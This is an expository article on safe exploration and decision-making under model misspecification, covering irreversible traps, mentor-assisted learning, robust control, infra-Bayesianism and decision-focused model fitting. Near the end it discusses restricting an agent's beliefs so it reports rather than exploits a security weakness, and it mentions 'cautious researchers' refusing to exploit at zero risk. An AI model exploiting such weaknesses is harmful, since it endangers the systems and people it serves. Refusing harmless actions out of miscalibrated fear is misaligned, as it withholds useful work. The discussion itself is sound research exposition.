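An agent that stays in the corridor loses 0.3 per round compared with opening the correct door. An agent that opens a door at random loses either 0 or 1 per round, for an average of 0.5. An agent that always opens the left door loses nothing in one world and is destroyed in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, every policy loses at least 0.3 per round, so it must lose at least that much in one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025)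 calls a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

At even odds, a Bayesian agent stays in the corridor because staying is worth 0.7 and opening a door is worth 0.5 on average. The methods that restored learning in the bandit all make the agent open a door. Forced trials do so by design, optimism does so because either door might lead to the good room, and Thompson sampling does so because opening one of the doors is optimal under every model it can draw. With Thompson sampling, the agent is destroyed half the time. Asymptotic optimality is a misleading standard here, because a destroyed agent meets it and an agent that stays in the corridor never does.

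Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict for agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment never offers a value close to the maximum, since an agent that had found near-perfect rewards could stop exploring. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability stop recurring.

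The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. As in Orseau's argument about AIXI, for any given plan, some computable environment matches the true one until the agent tries that plan once more, and then gives maximal rewards forever. To be optimal there too, the agent has to try the plan again, however often it has already done so. If a plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 trials.

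The theorem does not show that every exploring agent will be destroyed. An agent with a narrower model class may be able to rule out hidden rewards behind dangerous actions. A designer can also keep the agent away from anything that could destroy it, for example by locking the doors, though Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose much of its ability to act if nothing it did could destroy it. But an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in every possible environment must test options that might be fatal, so it cannot also be guaranteed to stay safe.

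### Resets and mentors

Resets remove the conflict by making every mistake temporary. If the agent returns to the corridor after every 1,000 rounds and the doors stay the same, it can open one at random in the first run and know the right one from then on. Over 100 such runs, it loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. This can work for training in a simulation, but not for a robot operating on a real patient.

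A mentor who knows the doors can help without any reset. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further conditions, an agent that asks more and more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent needs to know which situations resemble ones it has asked about, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these conditions and some assumptions about the inputs, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero.

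*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though some errors are irreversible. Learning can be slow when situations differ along many dimensions. With n dimensions, the regret bound grows as the number of rounds to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so with ten dimensions, a million rounds reduce the bound on average regret by only about half, ignoring constants.

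Both results compare the agent's performance with its mentor's, not with the best possible performance. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that can do better than its mentor. It acts on its own beliefs most of the time and hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and it hands over control less and less often. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that, with finitely many states and hypotheses, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

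An agent with a mentor still needs a good model class. Mentee assumes that its classes contain both the true environment and the mentor's policy. The two algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need no model of the environment, but they do need a known class of policies for the mentor. Their guarantees don't apply if the mentor's policy is outside that class.

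## Deciding well while distrusting the model

An agent that admits its models may all be wrong can choose more cautiously or change the models it considers. Cautious rules assume that some hidden part of the environment may be worse than the models predict, and they differ in how much worse they assume it can be.

### Guarding against nearby environments

Hansen and Sargent (2001) pioneered the use of robust control in macroeconomics. The agent has a model q of what follows each action, and imagines an opponent who replaces q with some other distribution p in order to hurt it. The further p is from q, the more the opponent has to pay. The value of an action a is therefore

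V(a) = min over p of [average payoff under p + KL(p‖q)/λ]

where λ measures the agent's concern that the model is wrong. When λ is close to zero, departures from the model are so expensive for the opponent that V is just the expected payoff under q. As λ grows, V approaches the worst payoff that q considers possible.

In the earlier insurance example, the agent comes to believe that a failure costing 100 has a 2 per cent chance, when the true chance is 10 per cent, so it doesn't pay 5 for insurance. With λ = 0.02, the imagined opponent raises the chance to 13 per cent, which makes the expected loss 13.1, and incurs a penalty of 7.1, which is added to the agent's value. Going without insurance is then worth −13.1 + 7.1 = −6.0, compared with −5 for buying it, so the agent correctly buys insurance.

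Because V is a minimum over all distributions, an action's true average payoff is guaranteed to be at least V minus 1/λ times the model's KL divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.084, so without insurance the agent loses at most 6.0 + 4.2 = 10.2 per period on average, and the actual average loss is 10. If the model is right, however, the agent pays 5 per period to avoid an average loss of 2, and with a fixed λ it keeps doing so however well the model predicts.

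Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, applied worst-case training to nine simulated control tasks. The resulting robust policies and a less conservative version both did better than ordinary policies when the researchers perturbed the environment.

### Caution that depends on the record

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets λ change with experience. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, calculates the robust value of each action under every model, and averages these values using its beliefs as weights. After t periods its concern is

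λₜ = Lₜ/(ct)

where c is a positive constant and Lₜ is the log-likelihood advantage of the best-fitting distribution of almost any form over the best model in the class. If the class contains the truth, λₜ goes to zero and the agent ends up maximising expected payoff. Otherwise, if the agent settles on an action, λₜ approaches the lowest KL divergence in the class for that action's data, divided by c.

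One of Lanzani's examples is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent considers only 90 and 40 per cent possible. It can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 40 per cent, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. Under Lanzani's rule, the lowest divergence is 0.081, and the agent stops betting on tails once λ exceeds 0.405. It therefore stays out if c is below 0.2. It still doesn't earn the average of 0.2 per toss it could get by betting on heads, because its beliefs settle on the 40 per cent model, under which that bet is worse than staying out at any level of caution.

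Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent following the rule earns a long-run average payoff at most slightly below what it could secure against every possible outcome, even if all its models are wrong. With the same c, its average payoff is close to the best available if one of the models is right or nearly right. Rules under which concern fades faster or slower than Lₜ/t lack one of these guarantees in some problems. However, the right c depends on the problem, and the proof requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does.

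The agent that assumes the chances of S and H sum to 1 fails this last condition because its best fit depends on which action it plays. If it always plays S, its model predicts the data perfectly, so its concern vanishes and it keeps playing S. Lanzani's rule thus responds only to errors that appear in the agent's data. Lanzani reports that an extension to patient agents restores good performance in bandit problems if the agents are patient enough.

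Caution also pushes behaviour towards actions with less uncertain results, which need not be better. The worker who thinks tax is a fixed proportion of income chooses an effort of 0.8 when 0.667 would be best. If v is the variance of the tax rate in the worker's model, concern lowers the effort to 1/(1.25 + λv). The worker then chooses the best effort when λv = 0.25, but chooses 0.571, which is too low, when λv = 0.5. The worker becomes concerned only if tax bills vary more or less than the model predicts. Lanzani connects the reduced effort to a survey in which about 40 per cent of people believed in a simplified linear tax schedule, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it.

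The buyer who ignores selection already offers too little, and caution pushes the offer lower still. An offer of zero has a certain payoff, so concern about the model makes buying look even less attractive.

The agent may also never settle on one action. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank's theory explains the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank's concern that the theory is wrong (λ) falls and it tries an aggressive policy. The theory explains the results of that policy badly, so λ rises and the bank switches back. Suppose the bank is indifferent between the policies at λ = 0.4, and that λ would be 1 if it always used the aggressive policy and 0 if it never did. If the share of time spent on each policy converges, the bank uses the aggressive one 40 per cent of the time in the long run.

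### Hypotheses that are sets of environments

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action, rather than a single distribution as an ordinary hypothesis does. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if that distribution changes from round to round in response to the agent. The agent picks the action whose worst average payoff over the set is highest.

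*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but not what the people in the house will do. A hypothesis can give exact probabilities for how the objects move and only set limits on what the people might do. The robot's hypothesis class then needs to contain only a true partial description of the world, which is much easier to provide than a complete one.

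An agent that chooses by the worst case needs a special way of updating, or it may abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent considers two possible environments. In both, a light turns red or green with equal probability. After green, the agent gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. After red, it can take a safe action worth 0.3 in both environments or a risky one worth 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Before the light comes on, planning to take the risky action guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while planning to take the safe one guarantees only 0.15. But if the light turns red and the agent considers only what can still happen, the risky action guarantees 0 and the safe one 0.3, so it switches to the safe action. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps what the green branch contributed to the average, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The agent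 therefore still compares 0.4 with 0.15 and follows its plan.

The theory measures regret against the *guarantee* of the true hypothesis, which is the highest average payoff that an agent who knew the hypothesis could secure in the worst case. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that for a broad class of bandit problems, an agent can keep its regret over T rounds growing only like √T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a general framework and made the bound depend less on the number of dimensions of the model class. They also improved the growth rate from T^(2/3) to √T for problems with finitely many states that restart after each episode. Their method is not computationally efficient.

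Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found the first efficient learner with √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. They had proved a T^(2/3) bound, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. The learner keeps a record of the average outcomes it has reason to think each arm can produce. This record starts out too small, so its worst case is better than the true one and the learner's estimates are optimistic. The learner plays the arm with the best estimate until the results depart too far from the record, then enlarges the record and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the record's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T.

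This efficient case is narrow, since actions and outcomes must lie in balls and each hypothesis must consist of linear constraints on average outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they have no efficient method unless P = NP. In one example, learning is hard even though finding the best arm under a known hypothesis is easy. Researchers do not yet know whether an efficient learner can achieve √T regret in the problems with states, and Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match. These bounds cover problems that restart, so they do not show how to learn in a world with traps.

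Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it gives up by being cautious (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses 1,000. The agent prepares for the worse case without estimating how likely the world is to be risky.

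| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that looks best. With the right prior, a Bayesian agent does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage comes from not having to choose a prior. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret equals the loss from 99 pulls of the worse arm. It learns which arm gives a reward more often, then avoids that arm because it would be the trap in a risky world.

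### How caution can deepen lock-in

Suppose an agent knows that action S succeeds with probability 0.6, but knows only that action H has a fixed probability of success between 0.1 and 0.95. The true probability for H is 0.9. An agent that maximises the worst case compares 0.6 with 0.1 and plays S. Playing S teaches it nothing about H, so the range stays the same and the agent plays S forever, averaging 0.3 fewer successes per round than if it played H.

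Patience does not lead this agent to try H. If H's chance of success is 0.1, any plan that includes a trial of H earns less than S would, so the plan guarantees less. A patient Bayesian who thinks all values in the range are equally likely expects H to succeed only 52.5 per cent of the time, but would still try it because it may turn out to be much better than S.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for agents who observe their own payoffs. The more averse agents are to uncertainty about which model is right, the larger the set of self-confirming equilibria. In the long run, agents learn the average payoff of the action they keep taking, whatever their attitude to uncertainty. The payoffs of untried actions remain uncertain, and greater aversion makes those actions look worse.

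A simplified version of one of their games shows how a new equilibrium appears. A player can take 1 for certain or guess whether an opponent will show heads or tails, which pays 4 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A Bayesian always guesses, because at least one of the two guesses has a probability of one half or more of being right, so it is worth at least 2. Suppose the player thinks that either all opponents show heads or all show tails, with equal probability. With a degree of aversion α, each guess is worth 4/2^α. This is 2 for a neutral player, with α = 1, but at α = 2 it equals the certain payoff of 1, so the player can take that instead. A player who never guesses sees nothing that could correct this belief. Battigalli and colleagues do not let players randomise here, though tossing a coin to choose the guess would secure an average of 2 against any opponents. A coin can't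 help the agent with S and H, because any use of H lowers the agent's guarantee.

Greater doubt can have the same effect as greater aversion. *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2025) defines doubt as a change in beliefs that brings more extreme possibilities into consideration, and finds that doubt can lead players to favour past behaviour. The agent would have played H at once if it had known that H's chance was between 0.65 and 0.95, but lowering the bottom of the range to 0.1 stops it from doing so.

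Infra-Bayesians can reply that the example puts all of the agent's ignorance into one hypothesis. If H's chance is fixed, each possible value can be a separate hypothesis. Under the true one, the agent can guarantee itself 0.9, so an agent that always plays S incurs regret of 0.3 per round and fails the theory's own standard. To avoid this, a learner has to be pessimistic within each hypothesis but willing to test the more promising ones, as Kosoy and Pathak's learner does.

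This reply works only if someone has split the broad hypotheses into narrower ones. If the only hypothesis is that H's chance may be anything from 0.1 to 0.95 in each round, the guarantee is 0.6 and an agent that always plays S has no regret. Aryal and colleagues defend such behaviour in a similar problem, where their agent never switches to the other arm however high its rewards are, because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive only until the agent chooses it. The agent can allow for this possibility and still learn if it also considers narrower hypotheses, such as that H's chance never falls below 0.85. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns about as much as the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis, which is at least 0.85 here if the narrower one is true.

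Another response is to supply the missing data. Battigalli and colleagues show that if what agents learn about others' behaviour does not depend on their own actions, aversion to uncertainty creates no new equilibria. So if someone can show the agent reliable records of H from elsewhere, the agent can stay cautious and still avoid the lock-in. But if H could destroy the agent and no such records exist, refusing to try it may be right.

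### Changing the models

The most direct change is to enlarge the class. If the agent can estimate S and H separately, trials of H will show that H is better, but a larger class usually takes more data to learn. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) finds that when a controller's class is slightly wrong, its regret includes a term proportional to time. When the error is small, this term matters little at first, and the simpler class can do better. For example, suppose that after T rounds a simple class has regret √T + 0.01T and a larger, correct one has regret 5√T. The simple class has lower regret for the first 160,000 rounds.

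Another option is to keep the model class but fit the model for good decisions instead of high likelihood. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) explains why this can matter when a controller has to work from noisy measurements. If the class doesn't contain the true model, the model with the highest likelihood may be wrong in a way that especially affects the control cost. Under *value equivalence*, a model is good enough if it gives the right expected payoffs for the policies under consideration, even if its other predictions are wrong.

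In the earlier record, S succeeded in 54 of 90 tries and H in 9 of 10. The agent that assumes the two chances of success sum to 1 estimates 0.55 for S by maximum likelihood, so it plays S. A decision-focused fit instead scores each model by how often its recommended action has succeeded. Models that recommend S score 0.6 and those that recommend H score 0.9, so the agent picks one of the latter and plays H. That model may still predict a 10 per cent success rate for S, but this error does no harm as long as the agent only has to choose between these two actions.

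With enough data on both actions, this method finds the model in the class whose recommendation yields the highest payoff, but it can't do so from data on S alone. It also uses the data less efficiently, because it evaluates H using only the ten trials of H. If H's true chance of success were 0.5, its success rate over ten trials would still exceed 0.6 about 17 per cent of the time. The model may also need refitting if the payoffs change.

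Xu and colleagues propose restricting the agent's model class so that the agent cannot represent beliefs that would justify a harmful action. In their example, exploiting a security weakness looks better than reporting it only if the risk of detection is below 0.45. If the agent can consider only risks of at least 0.5, it always reports the weakness, whatever its prior or data, which is a stronger guarantee than most other methods offer.

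The same restriction prevents the agent from learning that a feared action is harmless. Suppose a maintenance program can call a technician, for a reward of 10, or restart a failed server itself, for a reward of 100 if it works and −100 if it fails. The designers fear failures and allow only models in which at least half of all restarts fail. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, restarting would earn an average reward of 90, so the program gives up an average of 80 per incident by calling the technician. A record of 1,000 restarts with 50 failures would not change its choice, because the closest failure rate its models allow is 50 per cent. The "cautious researchers" in the prompt experiments behaved similarly when they refused to exploit the weakness at zero risk.

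Designers who know which action is harmful can remove it. This prevents the action as reliably as restricting the program's beliefs, without making its forecasts wrong. Restricting beliefs is more attractive when designers can't list the harmful actions in advance, as with a language model that writes free text. But they then need to know which beliefs would justify harm and how to exclude them from a neural network, which is much harder than removing models from an explicit list.

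### Choosing by the cause of the failure

| Cause | What can help | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the truth, but data on an action are missing | Exploration, or optimism between hypotheses | Trials cost payoff and may be unsafe; worst-case choice over one wide set makes the lock-in permanent |
| No model fits the data the agent sees | Lanzani's rule for a safe minimum; a larger class or decision-focused fitting for a better action | Lanzani's rule may forgo a better action; the other two need more data |
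| The model fits the agent's data but is wrong about other actions | Data on those actions, then a better class or fit | Lanzani's rule sees a perfect fit and relaxes |
| People or other programs respond in ways no fixed law describes | Hypotheses that are sets of distributions | The agent can be sure only of the worst-case payoff, and efficient methods are rare |
| The agent may come to underrate the danger of an action | Removing the action, or restricting beliefs | The agent can't benefit if the action is harmless |

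Some agents need two remedies in a particular order. The agent that assumes the chances of S and H sum to 1 first needs to try H. To make use of the results, it then needs either separate estimates of the two chances or a decision-focused fit.
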